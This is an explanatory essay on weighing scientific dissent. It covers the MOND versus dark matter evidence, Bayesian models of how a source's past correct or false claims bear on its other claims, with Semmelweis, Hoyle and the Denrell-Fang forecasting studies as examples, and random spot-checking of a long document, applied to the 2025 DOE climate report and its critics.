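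Hidden companions are the hardest thing to model. If one of the two stars is really a close pair, its extra mass and motion make the binary look faster, just as MOND would. Chae told Keith Cooper of Physics World that researchers must therefore use closer binaries, where both theories predict Newtonian motion, to estimate how common hidden companions are. Banik's sample did not include such binaries. But Chae's calibration works only if hidden companions are equally common in close and wide binaries. If they are more common in wide ones, the calibration would leave a false sign of MOND.

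The teams also disagree about which measurements to discard. Banik's team divided each pair's speed by that of a circular orbit and kept only pairs whose ratio had an error below 0.1. An error of 35 metres per second is about 7% of the circular speed for a typical pair 5,000 au apart, but 10% at 10,000 au, so the rule removes mostly wide pairs. Among pairs near the limit, it removes the faster ones first, because uncertainty about the stars' masses adds more to their error. Chae and Yoon (2026), in *Revisiting Data Quality Control and Multiple-star Modeling in Wide Binary Gravity Tests*, applied the rule to simulated Newtonian binaries and found that it made the widest pairs appear too slow. The bias disappeared when the errors were 20 metres per second.

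Newer studies have not ended the dispute. *Detection of Gravitational Anomaly at Low Acceleration from a Highest-quality Sample* (2026) reports an anomaly in 36 binaries with accurate velocities in three dimensions. *No Gravitational Anomaly in Wide Binaries from Forward Modeling of 3D Orbits* (2026) finds none. *A Quality Framework for Testing Gravity with Wide Binaries* (2026) also finds no evidence for MOND, but Chae and Yoon point out that its sample had only 61 binaries with low enough accelerations. They analysed about eight times as many and report an anomaly at more than 3 sigma, and more than 5 sigma in larger samples. Desmond warns that almost any unmodelled contamination will look like MOND. He recommends that teams test their methods on simulated data and commit to them before seeing the result.

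### The regularity and the theory

The radial acceleration relation is an empirical finding that one can calculate the acceleration in a disk galaxy fairly accurately from its visible matter and one constant. Many physicists accept this and also believe in dark matter, and galaxy clusters and Saturn's orbit are not evidence against the relation.

The relation has limits, and researchers can test them without settling what causes the relation. *A correlation predicting galaxies without dark matter* (2026) reports that galaxies that seem to lack dark matter follow a different sequence. *Cusps, cores, and one acceleration* (2026) fits 175 galaxies and finds that the relation is tight across the sample, although the fitted value of a0 varies from one galaxy to the next.

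Famaey and Durakovic show that the simple rule can't be a complete law of gravity, because two stars of unequal mass that obeyed it would pull on each other with unequal forces, and the pair would accelerate by itself. Milgrom and others have written equations that avoid this problem, and the predicted disturbance of Saturn's orbit comes from those equations. The simple rule's success in galaxies is therefore only partial evidence for any particular set of equations.

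### Which assumption to blame

When a prediction fails, either the theory or another assumption behind the prediction may be false. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended it to knowledge in general. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's law of gravitation predicted. Astronomers kept the law, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another unseen planet, but it did not exist, and the fault turned out to be in Newton's law.

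MOND's defenders can likewise blame the shortfall in clusters on ordinary matter that nobody has found. This explanation has some support, because astronomers' discovery of hot gas in clusters cut the apparent mass discrepancy from a factor of about 100 to about 6. Defenders of dark matter can blame the surprising regularity of galaxies on our poor understanding of how galaxies form.

The Atacama result shows how much an unmodelled effect can weaken the evidence against an alternative. Gallardo and colleagues measured how badly each force law fitted the data by chi-squared, which was 33.8 for MOND and 20.1 for the standard law. If the errors follow a bell curve, the data are about 940 times as probable under the standard law as under MOND, since e^(13.7/2) ≈ 940. However, the team did not model the external field effect, though they think it unlikely to matter. If there is a 10% chance that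 a full calculation would make MOND fit as well as the standard law, the ratio drops from 940 to about 10.

The team expect future surveys to make it possible to reject MOND's force law at 10 sigma. That would barely change the ratio of 10, because a more precise measurement doesn't make the calculation more likely to be right. A simulation that included the external field effect could change the ratio a lot.

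### Whether the repairs predict anything new

People can save any theory from a failed prediction by blaming other assumptions. The philosopher Imre Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes, his term for the series of theories that scientists develop from one idea. A programme's supporters keep a "hard core" of principles and change the "protective belt" of assumptions around it when a prediction fails. Lakatos counted a change as progress if it followed the programme's own plan for development, kept the earlier successes and made new predictions, at least some of which observation then confirmed. He called a programme degenerating if its changes did not meet this standard.

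In a 2020 book, the astrophysicist David Merritt used this measure to argue that MOND was progressing and the standard model was not. Duerr and Wolf, in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, disagree. They argue that the relativistic versions of MOND share too little to have a real hard core, that researchers built them by trial and error to fit known data, and that none has predicted a new fact that observations then confirmed. They also point out that Lakatos thought one could judge a programme only long afterwards, so no one can use his measure to decide which theory to adopt now.

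Duerr and Wolf seem right about the relativistic versions. But they grant that MOND predicts better than the standard model at the scale of galaxies, and later failures don't cancel Milgrom's original success.

Another repair adds fast-moving dark matter particles to MOND to account for clusters and the microwave background. *How does a MOND cosmology fare on Gpc scales?* (2026) simulated this combination and found that it does not match the observed large-scale structure. To its credit, the repair led to a new prediction, but the prediction was wrong.

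The standard model also has a mixed record by this measure. It predicted that sound waves in the early universe would leave a preferred distance between galaxies, which surveys found in 2005. Adjusting a model of galaxy formation until it reproduces the radial acceleration relation earns much less credit, because the relation was already known. Duerr and Wolf agree that the standard model is in a crisis in Kuhn's sense, but they consider MOND more ad hoc because it fits poorly with the rest of physics. This poor fit is a good reason to give MOND a low prior, but a reader who has done so shouldn't count it against MOND again after each test.

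### Scoring the tests

McGaugh's Case Western Reserve University scoreboard grades both theories on 36 tests. He writes that weighing them is "an entirely human and subjective exercise". Counting wins would be a poor way to do it, because nine of the 36 rows concern rotation curves and the relation between mass and speed, and MOND's successes in them largely follow from one formula. Someone could also change the score by splitting a test into more rows.

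A better method is to estimate how many times more probable each result is under one theory than under the other, allowing for the chance that some other assumption is wrong, and then multiply these ratios. Results that follow from the same formula should share one ratio. The ratios below are invented to show how the method works.

| Evidence | Favours | Ratio | Why it is not higher |
|---|---|---|---|
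| Regularities in galaxies | MOND | 20 | Dark matter may produce them in some way that nobody understands yet |
| Mass of clusters | Dark matter | 5 | Clusters may contain undiscovered ordinary matter |
| Saturn's orbit | Dark matter | 5 | Another version of MOND may predict a smaller effect |
| Microwave background and large-scale motions | Dark matter | 50 | A relativistic version of MOND may explain both |
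| Wide binaries | Neither | 1 | The teams' results conflict |
| No dark matter particle found | MOND | 1.5 | The particle may be one that the detectors can't find |

MOND wins two of these tests and loses three, which sounds close. But the ratios in its favour multiply to 30 and those against it to 1,250, so the evidence favours dark matter by about 42 to 1. For the two to come out even, the first ratio would have to be more than 800. McGaugh might accept that, since he calls the probability of such regularities in a universe with dark matter "practically zero". To agree with him, one has to be very sure that no future model of galaxy formation will produce them. (The table also leaves out hybrid theories and those nobody has thought of, which the three-way calculation put under "everything else".)

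The same rule applies to the consensus. Cooper reports that, in 280 days of data, the LUX-ZEPLIN experiment found no sign of the leading candidate for dark matter, a heavy particle that rarely interacts with ordinary matter. One such result is only weak evidence against dark matter, because it was quite likely even if dark matter exists. But if larger detectors search nearly the whole range where the particle could be and find nothing, physicists who move on to another candidate should also lower their confidence in dark matter.

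The James Webb Space Telescope has also found early galaxies brighter than astronomers expected from the standard model. Some astronomers suggest that stars were typically heavier then, but this explanation needs evidence other than the brightness it was meant to explain. MOND researchers had predicted that structure would form early, but MOND has no agreed cosmology, so it is hard to say how strong that prediction was.

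The ratio for galaxies matters most, and physicists could estimate it better than by guessing. Tian and colleagues suggest comparing their results with existing simulations of galaxy formation. If simulations that nobody had adjusted to fit these results gave the right slope and a small enough scatter, MOND would lose most of its best evidence. If the simulations kept failing as they became more realistic, a ratio of 20 would be too low.

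## What one correct claim says about the same person's other claims

Milgrom predicted how a galaxy's rotation speed depends on its mass years before anyone measured it. Someone who can't follow the arguments about galaxy clusters may wonder whether that success is a reason to trust him about clusters too. Similarly, Semmelweis's readers in 1861 who accepted that handwashing worked had to decide whether to believe what he wrote about distant epidemics.

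A correct claim is some evidence that the person who made it is reliable, and so it is some reason to believe their other claims. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to work out how strong that reason is.

### A model with two kinds of source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann describe a simple model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable or unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source asserts a claim if it is true and denies it if it is false. An unreliable source asserts the claim with probability *a* whether or not it is true. The listener starts with a probability *r* that the source is reliable and a probability *h* that the claim is true.

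A reliable source would make the claim only if it were true, so the probability that the source is reliable and makes the claim is rh. The probability that the source is unreliable and makes it anyway is (1 − r)a. By Bayes' rule, once the listener has heard the claim,

reliability = rh / (rh + (1 − r)a)

Suppose a doctor in Vienna thinks there is a 30% chance that Semmelweis is reliable, gives his claim about handwashing a prior of 10%, and thinks an unreliable man would be as likely to assert it as to deny it, so that a is 0.5. (These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier examples.) Then

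reliability = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.35) ≈ 0.08

Semmelweis has lost most of his credibility just by saying something improbable, but the probability of his claim has still risen from 10% to about 17%. There is an 8% chance that he is reliable, in which case the claim is true, and a 92% chance that he is not, in which case it keeps its prior of 10%.

If the doctor then tries handwashing and finds that it works, its improbability no longer counts against Semmelweis. A reliable source would certainly have asserted this true claim, and an unreliable one would have done so half the time:

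reliability = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46

If Semmelweis now makes another claim with a prior of 10%, the same calculation gives it a probability of 23%, compared with 17% for the first claim when the doctor heard it. Being right about handwashing has made him more credible, but his new claim is still more than three times as likely to be false as true.

A reader can easily count a claim's improbability twice. The 17% already includes the doubt that the claim casts on its author. A doctor who lowers Semmelweis's reliability to 8% because handwashing sounds improbable, and then uses that 8% to judge handwashing again, will get 12%. That figure would be right only if Semmelweis had made another, equally improbable claim and nobody had checked either one.

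### Degrees of reliability

In the Bovens-Hartmann model, a reliable source never makes a mistake, so a single false claim proves that the source is unreliable. The model is therefore a poor fit for dissenters who are right about one thing and wrong about another.

The philosopher Erik Olsson developed a model in which reliability is the probability that a source gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. A source with a reliability of 0.5 might as well toss a coin. One with a reliability of 0 is always wrong, so a listener who knew this could learn the truth by believing the opposite. The listener usually doesn't know the reliability and spreads probability over all the possible values. If their average is m, a claim with a prior of h has, once the source asserts it, a probability of

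mh / (mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), the simulated listeners start with an average of two-thirds for the chance that a source is right. This is close to Semmelweis's 65% chance of giving the right answer in the Vienna example, 30% through being reliable and 35% through luck. With the listeners' starting distribution, the average becomes (2 + hits) / (3 + hits + misses) after some of the source's claims have been checked. The table shows how probable a new claim with a prior of 10% becomes when the source asserts it.

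| What the listener knows about the source's earlier claims | Bovens and Hartmann | Olsson |
|---|---|---|
| There were none | 17% | 18% |
| One equally improbable claim, not yet checked | 12% | 12% |
| One, which was true | 23% | 25% |
| One, which was false | 10% | 10% |
| Two, one true and one false | 10% | 14% |

In Olsson's model, a dissenter who has been right once and wrong once is slightly less believable than a stranger, because the listener starts out trusting strangers a little. The dissenter's claims still count as some evidence.

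A dissenter can also be wrong most of the time without his endorsement making a claim less likely to be true. Suppose someone makes many claims, each with a 10% prior probability of being true, and nine in ten turn out to be false. We would expect the same result if his assertions had no connection with the truth. We should ignore such a person, but his attacks on the consensus give us no reason to become more confident in it.

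### When nobody can check the claims

The table's figures for true and false claims assume that somebody has found out which claims were true. Von Sydow and his co-authors call judging a source this way outcome-based updating, and it is how we learn to trust a pregnancy test.

Listeners can often judge a report only by whether it fits what they already believe, and they trust the source more if it does and less if it doesn't. Von Sydow and colleagues call this belief-based updating.

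In one set of simulations, artificial listeners received ten reports from a single source. Some revised their trust in the source after every report, and others kept it fixed at 0.66. Revising trust had little effect on the accuracy of listeners' beliefs, and slightly reduced it when the source was much better than chance. Neither group formed accurate beliefs when the source was usually wrong, because listeners who start out trusting mistake consistent falsehoods for consistent truths. Revising trust helped somewhat when listeners knew in advance how often claims of that kind were true.

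The team also simulated groups of 50 listeners who could talk to each other. Those who revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, but when the source was right only 66% of the time, listeners with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the group split permanently into camps because each side began to treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. These listeners were much simpler than people and had no motive to be biased, so the simulations show only that such splits can happen without bias. Even so, a reader who trusts a dissenter more because they agree has learned very little about the dissenter.

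### How people revise their trust

People judge speakers by whether their claims sound plausible. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate several speakers' reliability from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim by each. One speaker, Michael, was either a nurse or a drug addict, and recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Unexpected claims lowered the ratings by about 1.1 points and expected ones raised them by about 0.5. A repeat with 79 people found the same rise but was inconclusive about whether unexpected claims lowered ratings.

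In a further experiment with 416 people, two of the three groups read two claims by the same speaker and rated only the later one. For example, a sports reporter predicted the result of a horse race and then of a yacht race. People rated the later claim about 0.6 points less convincing if the earlier one had been unexpected, even though nobody had mentioned reliability and they did not know whether the earlier claim was false. So a dissenter may lose credibility on other subjects just for saying something surprising.

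Collins and colleagues also found that people believed a claim less after learning that an unreliable speaker had made it. That makes sense when a used-car dealer praises one of his own cars, but most unreliable speakers have no such reason to say the opposite of the truth, so it would be better to ignore their claims.

Other people's support can restore trust. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, told 100 people that an economist was completely certain the UK stock market would crash within six months. The participants, who had put the chance of a crash at 29% on average, then trusted the economist less. Their trust recovered as two more economists made the same prediction, and fell again when they learned that all three had studied at the same school. These results are roughly what Bovens and Hartmann's approach predicts. They also suggest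 that a dissenter gains less support from a group of former students than from the same number of people who reached the conclusion separately.

### Finding errors and building theories

In both models, a person is equally reliable on every kind of claim. Madsen and colleagues distinguish expertise, which depends on the subject, from trustworthiness, which is the intention to tell the truth. A carpenter may know a lot about wood and nothing about brain surgery, and she may still mislead a customer about wood if she is selling it.

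Finding a mistake in a theory also takes different skills from building a better one. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being sound. There is a 65% chance that at least one is faulty, so a competent critic will often find a mistake. But if the critic then builds a ten-step theory with the same care, there is only a 35% chance that every step is sound. Critics can also look through many papers and write about the one with a mistake, whereas a theorist has to defend the same theory against all the evidence.

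McIntyre and McKitrick were right about the centring in Mann's method, but Huybers found a scaling mistake in their own significance test. Moncrieff correctly objected to inferring a chemical fault from the drugs' success, but this gives very little support to her idea about emotional blunting. Both critiques are good evidence that the critics can find weak arguments. We should trust such critics more when they report another statistical slip or bad inference, but only slightly more when they explain how the world works.

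### Fred Hoyle

Fred Hoyle (1915–2001) was a British astronomer who helped discover how stars make most of the chemical elements. In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow and his colleagues argued that the elements had formed in the first minutes of a hot, dense universe. Their process could make little beyond helium, because no stable nucleus has a mass number of 5 or 8. Hoyle proposed in 1946 that the heavier elements formed inside stars.

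Carbon was the difficult step. Two helium nuclei can join to make beryllium-8, but it breaks up almost immediately, usually before a third can join it. In 1953 Hoyle calculated that stars could make enough carbon only if the carbon nucleus had an energy level about 7.7 million electronvolts above its lowest state. He persuaded sceptical physicists at the California Institute of Technology to look for it, and they found it. In 1957 he and three colleagues published a general account of how stars make elements, which astronomers still accept in outline.

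Hoyle also proposed the steady-state theory, with Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold, in 1948. According to this theory, the universe had no beginning, and new matter appears as it expands, so its average density never changes. This was a respectable view in the 1950s. Then counts of distant radio sources suggested that the universe had changed over time, and in 1965 astronomers reported the cosmic microwave background, which a hot early universe explains easily. Most astronomers gave up the steady-state theory, but Hoyle defended versions of it for the rest of his life.

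A colleague in 1955 might know about the carbon prediction but be unable to judge the cosmology. An unreliable theorist would hardly ever have named the right energy level, so we can set a at 0.05 instead of 0.5. The successful prediction then raises the colleague's estimate of Hoyle's reliability from 0.3 to 0.90. If the colleague gives the steady state theory a prior probability of 10% and returns a to 0.5 because this claim is much vaguer, Hoyle's support raises the theory's probability to 67%.

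That is far too high, even without hindsight, because the calculation assumes that someone who is good at nuclear physics is equally good at cosmology. Suppose the colleague thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the skill carries over, and uses the starting figure of 0.3 if it doesn't. Hoyle's reliability on cosmology then averages about 0.42, and the colleague would give the steady state theory a 21% chance of being right, compared with 17% if a stranger had proposed it.

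Hoyle later made claims even further from nuclear physics. He and the astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe argued that influenza arrives from space and, in the 1980s, that a famous fossil of the early bird *Archaeopteryx* was a forgery. Staff at the Natural History Museum in London found matching hairline cracks on the two halves of the slab, which a forger could not have added. Hoyle's success with carbon was a reason to read his next paper on stars, but it gave palaeontologists almost no reason to doubt the fossil.

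### Counting the misses

Hoyle named the energy level before the experiment, so we know that nobody picked it out afterwards as his best guess. We often hear about a dissenter's success only because it was a success. If someone makes 20 independent claims against the consensus, each with a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A better dissenter, whose 20 claims each have a 30% chance of being right, is almost certain to be right at least once. Learning only that someone has been right at least once therefore favours the better dissenter over this person by just 1.14 to 1. If we had picked one of the 20 claims at random and found that it was right, the ratio would have been 3 to 1.

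A person's dissenting claims are seldom independent, because they often share an assumption. The chance of at least one hit is therefore lower than 88%, but several hits may also be little more evidence than one. The same selection happens between people. If a thousand people each made one such claim, about a hundred would be right, and journalists would mostly interview those hundred. To judge a track record, we need the whole list of claims, preferably written before the results came in.

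### Correct forecasts of extreme events

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly forecasting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Careful forecasters know that such events are rare, so they give little weight to a single striking sign. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang thinks that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, and so make more of the extreme predictions that turn out to be correct.

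Suppose something extreme happens in 5 quarters out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts it twice and is right once, while a rash one predicts it 30 times and is right three times. A correct extreme forecast is then three times as likely to have come from the rash forecaster as from the careful one, even though the rash forecaster was wrong the other 27 times.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts in the Wall Street Journal. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the data as three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. *That guy who called the big one?*, an article about the study, explains that a forecast counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme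 forecasts "had, by far, the worst forecasting record".

The economist Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when most other forecasters expected it to be low. He had visited a jeans maker in California that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two periods before that prediction, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

One success can also make the next more likely, even when skill plays no part. Denrell points out in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Harvard Business Review, 2013) that a firm that got lucky one year starts the next with an advantage. The same could happen to a scientist whose early success brings in money and good students.

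But these results don't transfer directly to scientific dissent. Denrell and Fang define ability as average accuracy over many forecasts. Forecasters who stay close to the average prediction do well on that measure partly because individual errors cancel out in the average, so they may have no special insight. A scientist may also spend ten years on one disagreement, unlike someone acting on a hunch about jeans. Warwick Business School quotes Denrell as saying that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke, but that depends on how many the person made. If each had a 10% chance of being right by luck, two hits out of 40 would be unremarkable, but two out of two would be hard to explain by luck.

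Milgrom's rule, MOND, works in well over a hundred galaxies, so luck is a poor explanation for its success there, although that success is better evidence about the rule than about Milgrom himself.

### The correct contrarian cluster

People who are right about one unpopular view may tend to be right about others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI whose own track record is disputed, proposed this in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009). He first guessed that some people are generally more willing to hold contrarian views. Someone who thinks that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, for example, is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But other people reach an unpopular view by thinking carefully and correctly judging which experts to trust. The same habits should help them on other questions, so their opinions on unsettled ones might be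 worth knowing.

To find these people, Yudkowsky suggested asking ten thousand intellectuals about a long list of contrarian views. The survey would include a few claims he considered certain, namely that God does not exist, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and that "zombies", beings physically identical to us but without consciousness, are impossible. If people who got these right were unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would want to look into it more deeply. He had never heard of anyone doing such a survey, and said he mostly preferred to analyse the actual arguments.

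The choice of anchors is a serious problem. Physicists still disagree about many-worlds, and one commenter asked how someone who couldn't follow the mathematics could treat it as certain. Yudkowsky answered that an anchor has to be true but doesn't have to be easy to see. But if he is wrong about an anchor, the survey will select people who share his mistake. Even if he is right, it may select people who read the same things he does. He conceded that his three anchors had more in common with one another than with a subject such as diet.

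We can also check Yudkowsky's judgment a little on diet. He wrote that he took notice when critics could show that a field had ignored its own experiments for decades, and he gave Gary Taubes's attack on dietary science as an example. Taubes turned out to be right that the low-fat advice went beyond the evidence, but wrong that diets work only by restricting carbohydrate. The warning sign had pointed to a good critique, but it didn't show whether Taubes's alternative was correct.

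Surveys of the public partly support his guess about a general tendency. In *The Role of Conspiracist Ideation and Worldviews in Predicting Rejection of Science* (2013), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues found that Americans who believed in conspiracy theories were more likely to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food, though the strength of the link varied a lot. Political views were a strong predictor only for climate change. In *Not All Skepticism Is Equal* (2018), Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues also found that the predictors differed by subject. Conservative politics best predicted doubt about climate change, religiosity was associated with doubt about vaccines, and neither explained doubt about genetically modified food.

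These results suggest that people have a weak general tendency to reject consensuses and stronger tendencies specific to each subject. Yudkowsky said he would be wrong if contrarian views fell into separate groups with no correlation between them, but the groups here seem to be weakly correlated.

These surveys do little to show that correct dissenting views cluster in the same people, because the respondents who reject the consensus are mostly wrong. *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) covered seven such issues and found that the strongest opponents of the consensus knew the least but thought they knew the most. That is a reason to ignore a layperson's confidence, but it is less relevant to Moncrieff or Milgrom, who know their fields well. A proper test would be to ask specialists about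 many open disputes, wait until some were settled, and check whether those who had been right against the majority on one were also right against it on others.

### Honest error and deceit

Courts have long had to decide how far a false statement discredits the rest of a witness's testimony. One simple answer is the Latin maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). Judge Harris of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals traces it to the old common-law rule that disqualified convicted felons as witnesses. Perjury was a felony, so jurors had to disregard any witness they found had committed it at the trial. Some American judges therefore told jurors to reject all the testimony of a witness who had wilfully lied about a material matter. Few courts followed this rule, and later versions only allowed jurors to reject the testimony.

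The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore thought even this version was "worthless", because jurors already know they can distrust a liar. He considered the maxim "absolutely false" as a general rule about life, and complained that lawyers used it to demand new trials over unimportant points.

In Harris's own case, store detectives had caught him leaving with four bed sheets and two pillowcases he hadn't paid for. His lawyer wanted the judge to read the maxim to the jury because the detectives disagreed about whether they had discussed the case before the trial. Even if one of them was lying about that, it had little to do with whether Harris had taken the sheets. The court upheld the conviction and told judges in the District to stop using the instruction.

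Limiting the maxim to wilful falsehood is still useful outside court. Latimer, a judge on the US Court of Military Appeals, quotes an 1822 opinion in which Justice Joseph Story applied it to facts a witness could hardly be mistaken about, such as his country of birth or whether he had been aboard a particular ship. A witness who gets those wrong is probably lying. Similarly, a scientist can hardly be mistaken about whether she ran an experiment or how many patients she enrolled, but she can easily be mistaken about what the results mean.

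An honest mistake is mainly evidence about expertise, so it should lower our trust most on similar questions. A lie should lower our trust more broadly, because it is evidence about trustworthiness, and someone who invents data on one subject may well invent it on another. In the Bovens-Hartmann model, one false claim destroys all trust. That is far too harsh on people who make mistakes, but it is closer to how we should treat the unsupported word of someone who fabricates results.

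Semmelweis's table on overcrowding was misleading, but he probably didn't mean to deceive, because a few pages earlier he had described the transfers that distorted it. Hoyle also published evidence against his own side. In 1964 he and Roger Tayler calculated that ordinary stars could not have made all the helium in the universe, and they offered a hot early universe as one possible explanation.

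Honesty does not make someone reliable. If a dissenter would defend a theory whatever the evidence showed, their sincere support is no better evidence for it than a liar's. Hoyle was honest, but by the 1990s his support for a steady state was very weak evidence for it, because he had kept supporting it through so many unfavourable results.

Even a liar's claims can be true, and we don't need to trust the liar if we can check them. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk reported in 2004 and 2005 that he had made stem cells from cloned human embryos. Investigators at his university found that he had fabricated the results. He had also announced the first cloned dog, and after the fraud came out, nobody had reason to take his word for that either. The investigators had the dog's DNA tested and confirmed that it was a clone.

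## How to judge a whole document when most of its claims cannot be checked

One DNA test was enough to show that Hwang's dog was a clone, but a 140-page report may contain a thousand claims, and a reader can check perhaps ten in an afternoon. Ten claims picked at random give a rough but fair idea of the rest, while the ten that look most suspicious would only show how bad the worst claims are.

### Checking claims at random

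A simple method is to choose ten pages with a random number generator and take the first factual claim on each. The reader then looks up the source that the author cites for each claim and checks whether it supports the claim as worded. If it doesn't, the reader also notes whether the error makes the author's conclusion look stronger, weaker or, as with a misspelt name, neither.

Suppose three of the ten claims we checked are wrong. If we start by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the probability of an error rate p is proportional to p³(1 − p)⁷. There is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between about 11% and 61%, so we can't tell whether one claim in nine is wrong or more than half. Checking 30 claims and finding nine errors would narrow the range to between 17% and 48%. If all ten claims had been correct, there would still be a 5% chance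 that the error rate was above 24%.

The direction of the errors can tell us more than their number. Careless authors should make mistakes that hurt their case about as often as mistakes that help it. If each error were equally likely to lean either way, the chance that at least nine out of ten would lean the author's way is

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1%

If most of the errors we find favour the author's conclusion, that suggests bias, though not necessarily dishonesty, because people tend to double-check the results they dislike. This is a reason to distrust the unchecked claims that favour the conclusion more than the ones that don't. But three errors that all lean the author's way are weak evidence, since that happens by chance one time in eight if errors are equally likely to lean either way. To find ten errors, we would have to check about 33 claims at an error rate of 30%.

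### Looking for what is missing

A document can mislead even if every claim in it is accurate. Suppose 40 sound studies have tested whether a pollutant damages crops, and 30 of them found damage. An author describes ten of the studies accurately, but eight of those ten found no damage. Readers will think that studies finding no damage outnumber the others four to one, when studies finding damage are in the majority by three to one. An author who drew ten studies at random would get eight or more that found no damage about once in 43,000 tries.

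To find out whether a document omits relevant studies, a reader has to look outside it. The reader can pick studies at random from a rival review and see whether the author discusses them. Leaving out a study may be reasonable if its methods were poor, so the reader should also check whether the author gives a reason and applies the same standard to both sides.

### The Department of Energy's climate report

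On 29 July 2025 the US Department of Energy (2025) released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors. John Christy and Roy Spencer built the first satellite record of global atmospheric temperature. Judith Curry used to chair a department of earth and atmospheric sciences, Steven Koonin is a physicist who was chief scientist at the oil company BP, and Ross McKitrick was one of the two main critics of the hockey stick. They concluded that warming from carbon dioxide seems to do less economic damage than commonly believed, and that aggressive efforts to cut emissions may do more harm than good.

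The department published the report alongside a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Federal emission limits for vehicles depended on that finding.

Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University and Robert Kopp of Rutgers organised a reply of more than 400 pages by over 85 scientists, *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025). Its summary accuses the DOE report's five authors of misrepresenting the literature, citing it selectively and using faulty statistics or none. Yet Dessler, whose own research the report cited, told Waldman and Storrow (2025), in *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate*, that what the authors say is generally correct, "but it's carefully filtered". He was harsher a month later, when he called the report "a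 rats' nest of bad arguments". If his first description is right, a random check of the report's sentences would find few errors.

### Claims that mainstream scientists share

The five authors write that commonly used emission scenarios have overstated likely emissions. Many studies of climate damage have relied on RCP8.5, a scenario in which emissions climb steeply throughout the century. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, neither of them a climate sceptic, asked researchers to stop presenting it as "business as usual". The IPCC also judged emissions that high unlikely in its 2021 report. Matt Burgess, an economist who has studied the overuse of worst-case scenarios, told Waldman and Storrow that the five authors had cited him accurately.

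Dessler and Kopp answer that scenarios are meant to cover a wide range, and that emissions are now near the middle of it. That is true, but researchers may still have relied too much on the top of the range. The criticism matters for studies that treated RCP8.5 as the expected future. However, the middle scenario would very likely bring warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C above late nineteenth-century levels by late this century, which would still be harmful.

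The authors also say that climate models warm too fast, and some do. The IPCC's likely range for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.5 to 4 °C, but several of the newest models give more than 5 °C. Hausfather, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and three colleagues warned of this "hot model" problem in *Nature* in 2022. The IPCC had already dealt with it by estimating the range from several kinds of evidence rather than averaging the models. It also accepted, with medium confidence, that models overestimate warming high in the tropical atmosphere.

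The criticism that some models run hot is therefore fair, but it does little to weaken the IPCC's projections. The DOE report also uses the US Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet, to show that models exaggerate warming. According to Dessler and Kopp, models are as likely to underestimate as to overestimate warming across the areas of the Northern Hemisphere. In her reply, *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, Curry (2025) more or less admits choosing a region where models do badly, and defends the choice because the region matters economically. Its economic importance would be a good reason to warn farmers about the models' local forecasts, but it doesn't make the region a fair test of global ones.

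Comparing different parts of the document helps, as with Semmelweis's treatment of overcrowding. In one chapter the authors describe how fast the world has warmed recently and suggest that a drop in the Earth's reflectivity may be involved. Dessler and Kopp point out that if that drop came from cloud changes that amplify warming, the climate would be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the authors argue elsewhere. Curry says that the reviewers "completely miss the point" but doesn't explain why.

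### Claims about extreme weather and carbon dioxide

On extreme weather and the benefits of carbon dioxide, the two sides often make claims that could both be true.

| Subject | What the five authors emphasise | What Dessler and Kopp say they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | The number reaching the US shows no trend | Hurricanes intensify faster, bring more rain and cause worse coastal flooding |
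| Drought | Droughts defined by low rainfall | Soil and rivers have become drier in the western US |
| Heat | The 1930s still hold many US records | New record highs now outnumber new record lows |
| Wildfire | Fire management | Fire seasons are longer and vegetation is drier |
| Crops | Carbon dioxide helps plants grow | Heat and drying will outweigh the benefit in major farming regions |
| Deaths | Cold kills more Americans than heat | Heat deaths will increasingly dominate as warming continues |

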